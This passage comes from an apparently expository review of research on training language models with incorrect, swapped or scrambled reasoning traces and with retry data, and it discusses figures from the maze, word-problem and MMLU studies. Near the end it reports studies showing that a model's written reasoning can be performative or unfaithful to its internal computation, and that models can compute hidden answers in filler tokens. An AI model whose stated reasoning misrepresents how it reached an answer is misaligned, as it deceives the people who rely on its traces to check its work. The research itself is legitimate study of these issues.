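Students trained on wrong-answer traces scored an average of 12 points higher on the general tests than those trained on right-answer traces, and 4 points higher on tests of planning and medicine. In the reverse experiment, which trained students on MMLU and tested them on mathematics, the advantage was only 2 points, and the two largest students did slightly better with right-answer traces. One of the four mathematics tests has only 40 problems, and four of these problems account for most of Qwen2.5-7B's advantage from wrong-answer traces.

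The labels on the mathematics traces are also doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned 71% of the wrong-answer traces to the category "Evaluation System". According to its prompt, this category covers traces where the reference answer is wrong or the program failed to recognise a right answer. If Gemini was correct, these supposedly wrong traces were right. For MMLU, where the benefit was small, the share of such traces was 23%.

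This suggests a less interesting explanation for the large gains after mathematics training. Every right-answer trace ended in a form that the checking program could read and match, while the others may have ended in more varied forms. Training on the varied set may have made students better at answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. Answer format certainly affects these scores, since the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% on MMLU but less than 1% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

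Yu and colleagues found no such advantage. In their larger comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.6% on MMLU-Pro with right-answer traces and 48.7% with wrong-answer traces. With the same student model, Tian and colleagues obtained 32.7% with right-answer traces and 53.7% with wrong-answer traces. The two wrong-answer scores are fairly close, so the main question is why right-answer traces did so badly in Tian and colleagues' study.

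Overfitting from repetition seems unlikely to explain the low score in Tian and colleagues' study, although they trained for 20 passes on a small set and Yu and colleagues trained for three on a larger one. The score was already low after five passes, at 30.3%, and then rose slightly, whereas overfitting that builds up with repetition would have lowered it.

The two sets of traces may also cover different problems, because Tian and colleagues matched the number of traces but did not pair them by problem. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), for example, keeping only the 421 right-answer traces out of about 1,000 mainly removed long attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

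### Slower learning and more hesitation

Tian and colleagues attribute their result to the variety of the wrong-answer traces. They argue that right-answer traces follow a few similar patterns that a student model quickly memorises, and that the many kinds of error in wrong-answer traces keep it from relying on shortcuts.

Their first piece of evidence is the training loss. With right-answer traces, it dropped abruptly at the start of each new pass over the data, a typical sign of memorisation, whereas with wrong-answer traces it fell more gradually. The difference was small, at no more than about 0.02 per pass for most students in the early passes on MMLU. Harder problems could also produce this difference, because their solutions are less predictable.

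They also measured the entropy of the student's predictions, which is high when the student spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

H = − Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary. During the reasoning part of its own responses, the student trained on wrong-answer traces had an entropy of 1.01 on mathematics and 0.92 on other subjects, compared with 0.75 and 0.67 for the student trained on right-answer traces. Its entropy was about 36% higher on average. The student trained on wrong-answer traces also used more words such as "maybe", "wait" and "but", and fewer numbers.

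Tian and colleagues interpret the higher entropy as broader exploration. In one test problem whose answer is 5, the student trained on right-answer traces settled on 0, which the problem ruled out. The student trained on wrong-answer traces first got 3, kept checking and reached 5. Across several tests outside mathematics, this second student was more likely to find a right answer at least once in 4 to 32 attempts. But a teacher's traces probably contain more hesitation when it has trouble with a problem, so the student may simply have copied that hesitation. The students trained on shuffled steps showed that more reflection words do not necessarily mean better reasoning.

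### GLOW

Based on this analysis, Tian and colleagues developed gain-based loss weighting (GLOW), which trains on all traces but gives more weight to those on which the student is improving slowly. For trace i, the method compares the loss ℓ in the current pass t with the loss in the previous one:

Δᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ(t−1) − ℓᵢ(t)

wᵢ(t) = α · (1 − σ(β · Δᵢ(t)))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the overall size of the weights, and β sets how strongly they depend on the change in a trace's loss. In the first pass, every weight is 1. With α = 1 and β = 12, a trace whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.5. If its loss fell by 0.1, the weight is 0.23, and if it rose by 0.1, the weight is 0.77.

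The method does not use answer correctness, yet traces with wrong answers made up more than half of the most heavily weighted examples in most passes, and up to about 80% early in training.

Tian and colleagues report that GLOW improved Qwen2.5-7B's results outside the training subject by 5.51% over training on right-answer traces alone. Most of the improvement seems to come from including wrong-answer traces rather than from GLOW's weighting. After mathematics training, the student averaged 51.4% on the general tests with right-answer traces, 65.6% with an unweighted mixture and 67.3% with GLOW, so the weighting added 1.7 points. On the mathematics tests, it added 2.5 points to the unweighted mixture's 52.7%.

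The weights might also help simply by making training steps smaller after the first pass. As long as a trace's loss is falling, its weight stays below α/2, which is at most 0.75 for the values the researchers tried, so the steps shrink unless the optimiser compensates. A comparison run that gave every trace the average weight would separate this effect from the effect of weighting some traces more than others.

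### Information or regularisation

Wrong-answer traces could help because they contain useful steps, or because their errors act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. If regularisation were the main cause, the content of the errors should matter little. But in *Shape of Thought*, a student trained on wholly flawed traces did worse than an untrained one, which is evidence against regularisation as the main cause.

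Hou and colleagues provide further evidence that wrong-answer traces help because of the information they contain. Adding 98,641 wrong-answer traces to 39,623 right-answer traces improved the student's results outside mathematics. Three passes over the right-answer traces alone took nearly as much computation but did not work as well. The extra traces may have shown the student more ways to solve problems, since larger sets of traces in the same study covered more of the rarely used methods. The researchers did not test whether adding the same number of right-answer traces instead would have helped more.

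Yu and colleagues found that adding wrong-answer traces helped less as the number of right-answer traces grew. With only 512 right-answer traces, adding 2,560 wrong-answer ones raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 20.4% to 26.4%. The trend fits both explanations, since small datasets offer less information and are easier to overfit. In the 512-trace comparison, the mixture also received six times as many training updates.

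The same researchers tested students on the problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right-answer traces. The student had seen an average of almost nine wrong-answer traces per problem. If these ended in different answers, the sound steps recurred across traces, but no single wrong answer was repeated often enough to stand out.

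Yu and colleagues caution that their wrong-answer traces came from a competent teacher and that many were nearly correct. The same is probably true of most traces in the other studies, except those written to be wholly flawed. A weaker teacher may make mistakes that are more frequent and more alike. Gemma-2-2B's poor results when fine-tuned on its own wrong-answer traces are consistent with that.

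## Traces swapped between unrelated problems

A swapped trace comes from a different problem but is followed by the correct answer to the current one. By contrast, even a trace that ends in the wrong answer usually concerns the problem it comes with. Two experiments on small models trained from random weights gave seemingly conflicting results. Valmeekam and colleagues found that models learned about as much from swapped traces as from clean ones in mazes, and sometimes much more. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) found that swapped traces were worse than no traces in word problems.

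### How A* produces a trace

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls, and the model has to write a path from a start to a goal. A path counts as correct if it moves only between neighbouring free cells and reaches the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

A* searches for the path by giving every cell it reaches a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score from its list of cells to explore, marks it as finished and adds its free neighbours to the list. It prints "create" when it adds a cell and "close" when it finishes one, followed each time by the cell's coordinates and its g and h values.

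Suppose the start is (0, 0), the goal is (2, 0), and a wall at (1, 0) blocks the direct way. The trace begins like this:

create 0 0 c0 c2, close 0 0 c0 c2, create 0 1 c1 c3, close 0 1 c1 c3, create 1 1 c2 c2

The trace ends with "close 2 0 c4 c0" because the detour takes four moves. If the trace jumped from its second operation to "close 2 1", the researchers' checker would reject it because no earlier operation had created that cell. The checker rejects a swapped trace almost at once, usually because it begins at another maze's start cell.

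### Mazes with another maze's trace

Valmeekam and colleagues used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained some models on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two free cells. They trained others on 500,000 mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier project that trained transformers on A* traces. In these mazes, randomly placed walls cover 30 to 50% of the grid, so there can be loops and open areas.

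The tests also included two other kinds of maze without loops, made with Kruskal's algorithm and a randomised depth-first search, and caves that a random walk carves out of a solid grid (Drunkard's Walk). The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
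| Wilson, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, clean | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, clean | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

None of the models trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace. With Wilson mazes, they did about as well as the clean-trace models, and the differences on loop-free mazes are small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than models trained on answers alone. The paper gives no answers-only result for Searchformer-style training, so it does not show how much either kind of trace helped there.

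In Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, the swapped-trace model trained on Searchformer-style mazes led by 33 points both on that kind of maze and on caves, which were new to it. On loop-free mazes, which were also new, it led by only 5 to 9 points. The advantage seems to come with open layouts, whether or not they are familiar, although the researchers stress in the abstract of the journal version (2026) that swapped-trace models generalise better to unfamiliar problems. When they repeated the training from different initial weights, the lead on caves and Searchformer-style mazes shrank to about 22 points.

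The clean-trace model may struggle with open layouts because it has to write a search of the actual maze, whereas the swapped-trace model can stay with familiar text by writing a search of some other maze. Averaged over the five tests, 31% of the clean-trace model's traces contained a malformed operation, compared with 4% for the swapped-trace model. The published shares of correct answers and valid traces imply that at least 25 of those 31 percentage points come from mazes the clean-trace model failed to solve. The two models' average accuracy differs by 17 points, so malformed traces could account for the whole gap.

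Another test of the clean Wilson model fits this explanation. The model solved only five of 100 grids in which the start and goal lay in free space, and it often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Training on clean traces may therefore have given worse results because these traces are harder to complete in unfamiliar or open surroundings, even if their content is useful when the model completes them.

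### The same test on a pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a much larger model that was already pretrained, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. This time they wrote the A* operations as English sentences. The table again gives the percentage of mazes solved.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
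| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Clean traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because swapped traces still raised accuracy far above the untrained model's. But training on answers alone did slightly better than training on swapped traces on the three loop-free kinds of maze and much better on caves, so the swapped traces brought this model no clear benefit. Clean traces beat swapped ones in every column, with a 23-point lead on the depth-first mazes.

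The researchers suggest that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems in pretraining and only needed to learn the answer format. The larger model may also have enough layers and prior skill to find a path without written steps. So far, the large gain from swapped traces has appeared only in models trained from random weights.

### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

The researchers varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few traces and rose again as the share approached 100%. At that end, accuracy matched or exceeded the level reached with clean traces. They conclude from this U-shaped curve that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness.

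The curve could also come from dividing the training data between two tasks. A model can use a genuine trace to find the path, but it has to ignore a foreign one. It can usually tell them apart from the first coordinates, because a foreign trace starts at the maze's start cell only by coincidence. With half the traces swapped, the model has 25,000 examples of each task instead of 50,000 of one. If this is the cause, the dip should shrink with more data, but the paper reports mixtures only for the smaller training set.

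The researchers then trained the mixed models further with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes 16 attempts at each maze, and training makes the attempts that end in a correct path more likely. The reward does not depend on the trace. The table gives results on Wilson mazes, and its validity columns cover only correct paths.

| Swapped traces in training | Accuracy before | Valid traces before | Accuracy after | Valid traces after |
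|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 |
| 50% | 61.8 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 73.6 |
| 75% | 60.0 | 30.3 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

Models trained on mixtures with more swapped traces were slightly less accurate before GRPO but more accurate afterwards. Results were similar for the larger unmixed sets, where GRPO raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 79.9% to 89.6% for the clean-trace model and from 83.3% to 99.5% for the swapped-trace model, which still never wrote a valid trace.

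The effect on validity depended on the mazes. For the clean Wilson model, the share of correct paths with a valid trace stayed near 98%. For the clean Searchformer-style model, accuracy on caves rose from 62.1% to 91.2%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 85.2% to 45.7%. Over all five tests, this model's malformed traces fell from 31% to 22%, while traces whose first error was closing a cell not on the list rose from 18% to 40%. The model apparently learned to write well-formed text that led to a correct path while dropping some of A*'s bookkeeping.

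### Word problems with another problem's trace

Puduppully and colleagues ran the comparison on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. A line of a trace might read "Define Shelf's Boxes as b; so b = 3 + a = 3 + 18 = 21". A checker can verify every line because the program that generates a problem also determines which quantities each step should use.

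The models had 124 million parameters and trained on about 51 million fresh problems with up to 15 operations. The researchers tested them on 4,096 problems for each number of operations, including counts above 15. Swapped traces came either from any other problem or from one with the same number of operations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training traces | 1 to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
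|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Swapped, same number of operations | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |

The 81.7% in the first column comes mostly from short problems, so it is less similar to the maze result than it looks. Nearly half of the problems in that test have four operations or fewer, and the swapped-trace model solved almost all of them. It solved 89% of problems with six operations, 66% with eight and 37% with ten. At 20 operations and above, its accuracy was close to the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. Zero is a common answer because one zero makes every later product zero.

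The swapped traces contributed nothing to these scores, since the no-trace model solved 85% of the problems with eight operations, 18 points more than the swapped-trace model. Learning to write traces from unrelated problems may take up some of a small model's capacity, or the irrelevant names and numbers may interfere with the answer. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

At test time, the models always chose the most probable next token. For a problem about sharks and another about newts, the swapped-trace model wrote the same three lines about canned peas and canned broth, changing only some variable letters. This is expected if its traces don't depend on the problem, because choosing the most probable token then produces the same trace every time. In these examples, at least, the trace was stock text that carried no information about the problem.

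### Scrambled sentences

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on genuine traces with scrambled beginnings. They shuffled together all the tokens in one or more whole sentences at the start of each trace and left the remaining sentences intact. In a trace of five sentences, a setting of 30% scrambles the first two.

The percentages refer to the share of sentences scrambled, not tokens. Every setting scrambles at least one whole sentence, so the lowest, "10%", scrambled 21% of the tokens on average. The "50%" setting scrambled 45%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

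| Sentences scrambled | Tokens scrambled | 1 to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% | 21% | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 29% | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% | 45% | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 61% | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The lowest setting did not measurably reduce accuracy. Its small lead over clean traces at 23 operations is weak evidence of a benefit, because two clean-trace models trained the same way differed by ten points at that level. With 30% scrambled, accuracy on the hardest problems fell by half but stayed above the no-trace model's. The near-zero scores in the last two rows are harder to interpret. At 75%, the models mostly failed to finish their output on problems beyond the training range, so they missed the points they would have earned by guessing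 zero.

A model can still use a scrambled block as notes. In one published example, the model wrote an unreadable block and then continued with "T = B = 13" and a later step that used 22 for K. Both numbers were the correct values of quantities it had never properly defined. In another example, it used a 5 from the block instead of the 19 it needed, and the mistake carried through to the answer.

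The damage was probably also less harmful because it was in the first sentences. Each step of a clean trace uses only quantities from earlier steps, so the first calculations have the fewest prerequisites, and a model can often do them without writing them out. The researchers did not test scrambling the last sentences instead, which would show whether the amount of damage or its position matters more.

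A related experiment added true but unnecessary steps. When every training trace calculated all the quantities in the problem, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 86.5% at 15 operations but rose from 58.0% to 68.7% at 23. A second model trained this way scored 67.0% on the hardest problems, while three clean-trace models scored between 47% and 59%. Unlike steps from unrelated problems, these steps seem to have helped with longer problems, perhaps because calculating more quantities per question gave the model practice with longer traces.

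### Extra computation

A swapped trace in a maze still gives the model many extra passes through its layers before it chooses a path. Pfau and colleagues' experiment with dots shows how meaningless tokens could be useful. Suppose the task is to find out whether any three of twelve items sum to zero. The twelve items form 66 pairs. One layer can add up a different pair at each dot, the next can look for a third item that cancels each sum, and the answer position only has to check whether any dot found a match. The model can process the pairs in parallel, so it needs many positions but few layers.

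Language models did not initially seem to use filler in this way. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with dots than when answering immediately. By 2026, Brauer and colleagues had found hidden computation in much larger models. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two atomic numbers, its internal states contained the first number early in the filler, the second later and the sum just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, its internal states usually contained both numbers but not the sum.

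They also tested whether the model used these states. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the internal states at the dots from one question to the other. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

A small maze model could similarly work out the path while writing about a different maze, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Pfau and colleagues' models needed parallel written steps to learn from, and the models trained entirely on swapped traces had none.

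Filler also has a theoretical limit, because it cannot replace written steps when each result depends on the one before. Researchers believe that a transformer without written steps cannot decide whether two points are connected in arbitrarily large networks, and finding a way through a maze involves this problem. The limit concerns mazes of unlimited size, so it does not rule out success on a 30 × 30 grid.

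The foreign traces could instead have helped during training. A path contains far fewer tokens than a trace, so the answers-only model had much less text to learn from about how coordinates work and which cells are neighbours. A model can learn these things as well from a foreign trace as from a genuine one. This would explain why Qwen3-8B, which had learned about numbers and grids in pretraining, gained nothing over answers alone.

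Two experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could mask the swapped traces from the loss, which would keep the extra positions but remove most of the training signal from the traces. They could also use Brauer and colleagues' method to copy the internal states at the trace tokens from one maze to another. If the path changed, the model must have stored information about the maze in those states. Valmeekam and colleagues report neither test.

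On the word problems, swapped traces had the same number of operations as the problem, so the model had more positions for computation on longer problems. It still did worse than the model that answered immediately, which does not fit the explanation that traces help by providing extra computation.

### Consistency of form

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, interpret the U-shaped curve as a sign that a model mainly needs a consistent pattern to fit. This could explain why mixed traces did worse than traces that were all clean or all swapped, but not why traces helped at all. Training on answers alone is also consistent, yet the model trained that way solved only 10% of the Wilson mazes.

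Consistency also fails to predict the result for word problems. The swapped traces there were all well formed and all irrelevant, so they were related to the problem as consistently as in the mazes. Models trained on them still failed on longer problems, while models trained on traces that began with a random jumble and ended with genuine steps did much better. A model may need consistent form to write a trace that ends properly, as the 75% scrambled traces suggest, but consistent form cannot replace usable content when the model needs that content.

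### Dependent steps without notes

Puduppully and colleagues propose that mazes and word problems become harder in different ways. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout but the same size, while a longer word problem requires more calculations in sequence. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only so many dependent calculations before it has to write down a result. Unlike clean traces, swapped traces don't contain the intermediate results for the problem being solved.

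This fits the word-problem results best. Without a trace, accuracy was 98% at five operations, 73% at nine, 49% at eleven and 25% at fifteen. With swapped traces, accuracy followed a similar curve but fell at slightly fewer operations. The results for lightly scrambled traces also fit, because the model had to do only the first few steps without readable notes and could write out the rest.

The mazes fit less well. A Wilson maze has only one route, which can be long, so the task seems to require many dependent steps. The answers-only model's low accuracy supports this. Because the path is written one move at a time, a model can work out its position from earlier moves, which it can't do in a word problem whose answer is a single number, but the answers-only model had this advantage too. Swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% even though they contained no notes about the maze being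 solved, and no experiment has yet explained how.

A direct comparison would test models on mazes that require longer searches than any in training. Valmeekam and colleagues did this only with clean traces, and accuracy fell from 67.8% on searches of familiar length to about a quarter of that on the longest searches. If the accuracy of a model trained on swapped traces fell much faster, as in the word problems, both datasets would show the same limit. Otherwise, the maze results would need a different explanation.

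### Right answers with invalid traces

Models trained only on clean traces also wrote invalid ones. On the word problems, Puduppully and colleagues found that the trace was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. They conclude that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid derivation as problems get harder.

The individual errors suggest a closer connection between trace and answer than the 31.6% implies. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had an invalid trace:

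| First problem found by the checker | Number of traces |
|---|---|
| The text does not follow the required form | 352 |
| A step uses the wrong quantity, but the value is the same | 234 |
| A step produces a wrong value that is later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A step produces a wrong value that cancels out or is never used | 24 |
| Other errors | 21 |

In about half the cases, the model made a mistake that didn't affect the result, so it may have followed its written steps and been lucky. Some malformed traces are also nearly correct, such as one where the model wrote a capital U for a variable it had defined as a lowercase u. These traces don't show that the model found its answer another way.

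Validity also remained a strong sign of a correct answer. On the hardest problems, 68% of the correct answers had a valid trace, compared with 6% of the wrong ones. Answers with a valid trace were correct 94% of the time. The exceptions arose because the checker verifies which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them.

The exact rate of invalid traces may also depend on how well the model has learned the task. Ye and colleagues, who created the dataset, reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions to 23-operation problems were correct in both steps and answer. The main model of Puduppully and colleagues reached 39.7% on the same measure, and doubling its training raised this only to 41.3%.

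### Do traces have meaning for the model?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue from the maze results and related work that people should stop describing traces as a model's thoughts. They propose treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model learns to write because it makes a correct answer more likely. It need not make sense to a reader. They also report an experiment in which people saw a model's answers either alone or with its traces. The traces made people more likely to accept the answers, including wrong ones.

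Valmeekam and colleagues say that traces can, but need not, have a meaning that people understand, and they recommend checking a model's solutions instead of trusting its steps. A model trained on swapped traces proves that a useful trace can be meaningless to a reader, but not that a model trained on clean traces ignores their meaning, because the two models may solve the same maze in different ways.

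Puduppully and colleagues, who include two researchers from the maze study, are even more cautious. They note that a model that writes an invalid trace may still be computing soundly internally, and that they did not measure whether the answer depended on the written steps. They also found that the content of the trace mattered greatly on long word problems, which is the most relevant evidence against generalising from the mazes.

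They do show that a trace can give a misleading impression of planning. The clean traces calculated only the quantities needed to answer the question, and models trained on them did the same, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of planning. But the training problems always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers kept the text of a problem with 20 operations but asked about a different quantity, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Nearly all of these steps led towards the answer to the original question. The model still usually left out unnecessary steps, so the result weakens the evidence for planning but doesn't rule planning out.

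Evidence from larger models working in ordinary language is less direct. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used nine models' internal states to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the model kept writing after its internal answer had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps barely affected accuracy. Agreement ranged from 4% to 92% across combinations of model and test, so the average is a poor guide to any particular trace. The method tracks only the final answer, so it could miss other uses of a step, such as checking a result.

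Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) shows that researchers disagree widely about such findings. William Merrill, who worked on the dots experiment, told the magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's model reasons as a human would, and dismissed critical studies from 2025 as unscientific. Bubeck objected specifically to a study by Apple, attributing its results to a training quirk in older models. That objection does not address the maze results, because the researchers controlled all the training data and could check every step.

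## Pretraining on mistakes followed at once by corrections

In retry data, each mistake is marked and immediately corrected, unlike in swapped and corrupted traces. Ye and colleagues found that small models pretrained on retry data solved more long word problems than models pretrained on clean traces, even when the retry data contained as many mistakes as correct steps.

### Calculating a quantity too early

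The problems come from iGSM, the dataset in which swapped traces later proved worse than no traces. Each problem has an underlying graph of quantities that depend on one another, and the model can calculate a quantity only when it has the values of all the quantities on which that quantity depends. The arithmetic is deliberately easy. Numbers wrap around after 22, so 17 + 13 gives 7, and the solutions break longer sums into operations on two numbers.

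In the medium version of iGSM, models train on problems with up to 15 operations and are tested out of distribution on problems with 20 to 23. In the hard version, they train on problems with up to 21 operations and are tested on problems with 28 to 32.

Models trained on clean traces most often fail by starting to define a quantity too early. Once a model has written "Define Shelves as", it can't erase the words, even if it still lacks a number it needs to count the shelves. Training on retry data gives the model a way to retract such a step, using a special token called BACK.

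Take an invented problem in the same style. A library has 17 atlases and 13 novels. Its number of shelves equals the atlases plus the novels, and it has three times as many lamps as shelves. How many lamps does it have? A trace with one inserted mistake could run like this:

Define Atlases as a; so a = 17. Define Shelves as BACK. Define Novels as n; so n = 13. Define Shelves as s; so s = a + n = 17 + 13 = 7. Define Lamps as m; so m = 3 × s = 3 × 7 = 21. Answer: 21.

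Ye and colleagues inserted a mistake before each correct step with probability p, the retry rate. After each mistake they inserted another with the same probability, always choosing at random among the quantities that were not ready. The expected number of mistakes per step is therefore

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

which is 0.25 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.5.

### Accuracy at equal training tokens

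The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from random weights on freshly generated problems, using about 39 billion tokens for the medium version and 52 billion for the hard one. They used the same number of tokens at every retry rate. Mistakes make traces longer, so training on retry data covered fewer problems. They counted a solution as correct only if a program verified every step.

The table gives percent accuracy on the longest test problems, with the question placed after or before the description. The last column averages accuracy over all tests, including those with shorter problems.

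| Retry rate | Medium, question last | Medium, question first | Hard, question last | Hard, question first | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.9 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 |
| 0.2, mistakes masked | 87.8 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 96.3 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
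| 0.5, mistakes masked | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 97.7 |

Each figure is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating text, so differences of a few points mean little. But the gains generally grow with the retry rate in all four columns, and they reach 16 points on both medium tests at a rate of 0.5. There was almost nothing to gain on problems of familiar length, because the clean-trace model already solved at least 99% of them.

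Masking the mistakes made no consistent difference. At each of the four rates tested with and without masking, the two averages were within 0.2 points of each other.

### Why the model does not learn to err

Suppose two quantities are ready and eight are not. At p = 0.5, the next sentence names a ready quantity half the time and an unready one half the time. Each correct option then has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06, so a model that always picks the most probable option picks a correct one.

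With k correct and m wrong options, each correct one is more probable as long as

(1 − p)/k > p/m

At p = 0.2, this holds if there is more than one wrong option for every four correct ones. At p = 0.5, it holds only if the wrong options outnumber the correct ones, which may not be true at every step.

The models behaved much as this predicts. At p = 0.2, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, although its training traces contained one such correction every four steps. At p = 0.5, it went back two to four times, and less often if the mistakes had been masked. One reason could be that the model writes a name token by token, so the probabilities of wrong options that begin with the same word add up. If five of the eight wrong names began with "Central" and neither correct name did, that word would have a probability of 0.31, higher than that of either correct option.

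At p = 0.2, the model retried so rarely that its solutions were hardly longer than clean ones, so extra computation at test time cannot explain the gain. The model also did not pad its solutions with unnecessary steps.

### How small error rates compound

Repairing mistakes can matter in a long solution even when mistakes are rare. If each of 23 steps had an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, 0.99²³, or about 79%, of solutions would be correct. If the model repaired four out of five mistakes, the rate of unrepaired mistakes would drop to 0.2% per step, and about 95% of solutions would be correct.

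These figures are illustrative and were not fitted to the data, though they are close to the measured ones. The clean-trace model solved 99.1% of the problems with exactly 15 operations. If its error rate per operation had stayed constant, it would have solved 98.6% of those with 23, but it solved only 77.7%. Mistakes evidently become much more frequent when a problem is longer than any in training, and retry data helped most on those problems.

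### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

A model trained only on clean traces already contains information about its mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state just after the model names a quantity and predicts whether that quantity is ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time over all quantities, but when the model had made a mistake, the probe detected it only about 60% of the time.

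The researchers then used such probes during generation. Whenever a probe detected a mistake, they deleted the sentence and had the model sample a new one, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on retry data raised it to 95%. Keeping up to 32 candidate solutions in parallel and choosing the most probable did not noticeably help either.

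Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from noticing them and trying again at random. But in one of their control experiments, random regeneration improved accuracy significantly when they replaced the probe with a perfect detector, so part of the shortfall came from faulty detection. Retry data also train detection, since the model has to predict BACK after every wrong name.

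Faulty detection is probably not the whole explanation. If every failed solution contained one mistake, and regeneration repaired the 60% of mistakes that the probe detected, accuracy would have risen to about 91%. A model that assigns high probability to a wrong step may sample it again.

### Fake mistakes

Real traces do not come with a graph that shows which steps would be premature. Ye and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of mistake that are easier to generate. One inserts a later step from the same solution too early. The other names any quantity in the problem that the solution has not yet used. Both can produce "mistakes" that are valid next steps. The table gives average accuracy over all tests, in percent.

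| Retry rate | Genuine mistakes | Later steps | Unused quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

At low rates, later steps worked as well as genuine mistakes and clearly better than clean traces (91.8%), but at a rate of 0.5 they did far worse than clean traces.

The collapse makes sense if the model learns to take back valid steps. Suppose only steps A and B remain, and either is equally likely to come first. When A comes first, the fake mistake has to be B. At p = 0.1, BACK follows B in one in ten of the traces where B appears at this point. At p = 0.5, it follows B in half of them, although B is always a valid step. Masking removes the wrong name from the loss but not the BACK after it, so it should not help. It did not help, and the average with masking was 73.1%.

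### Better corrections or better first attempts

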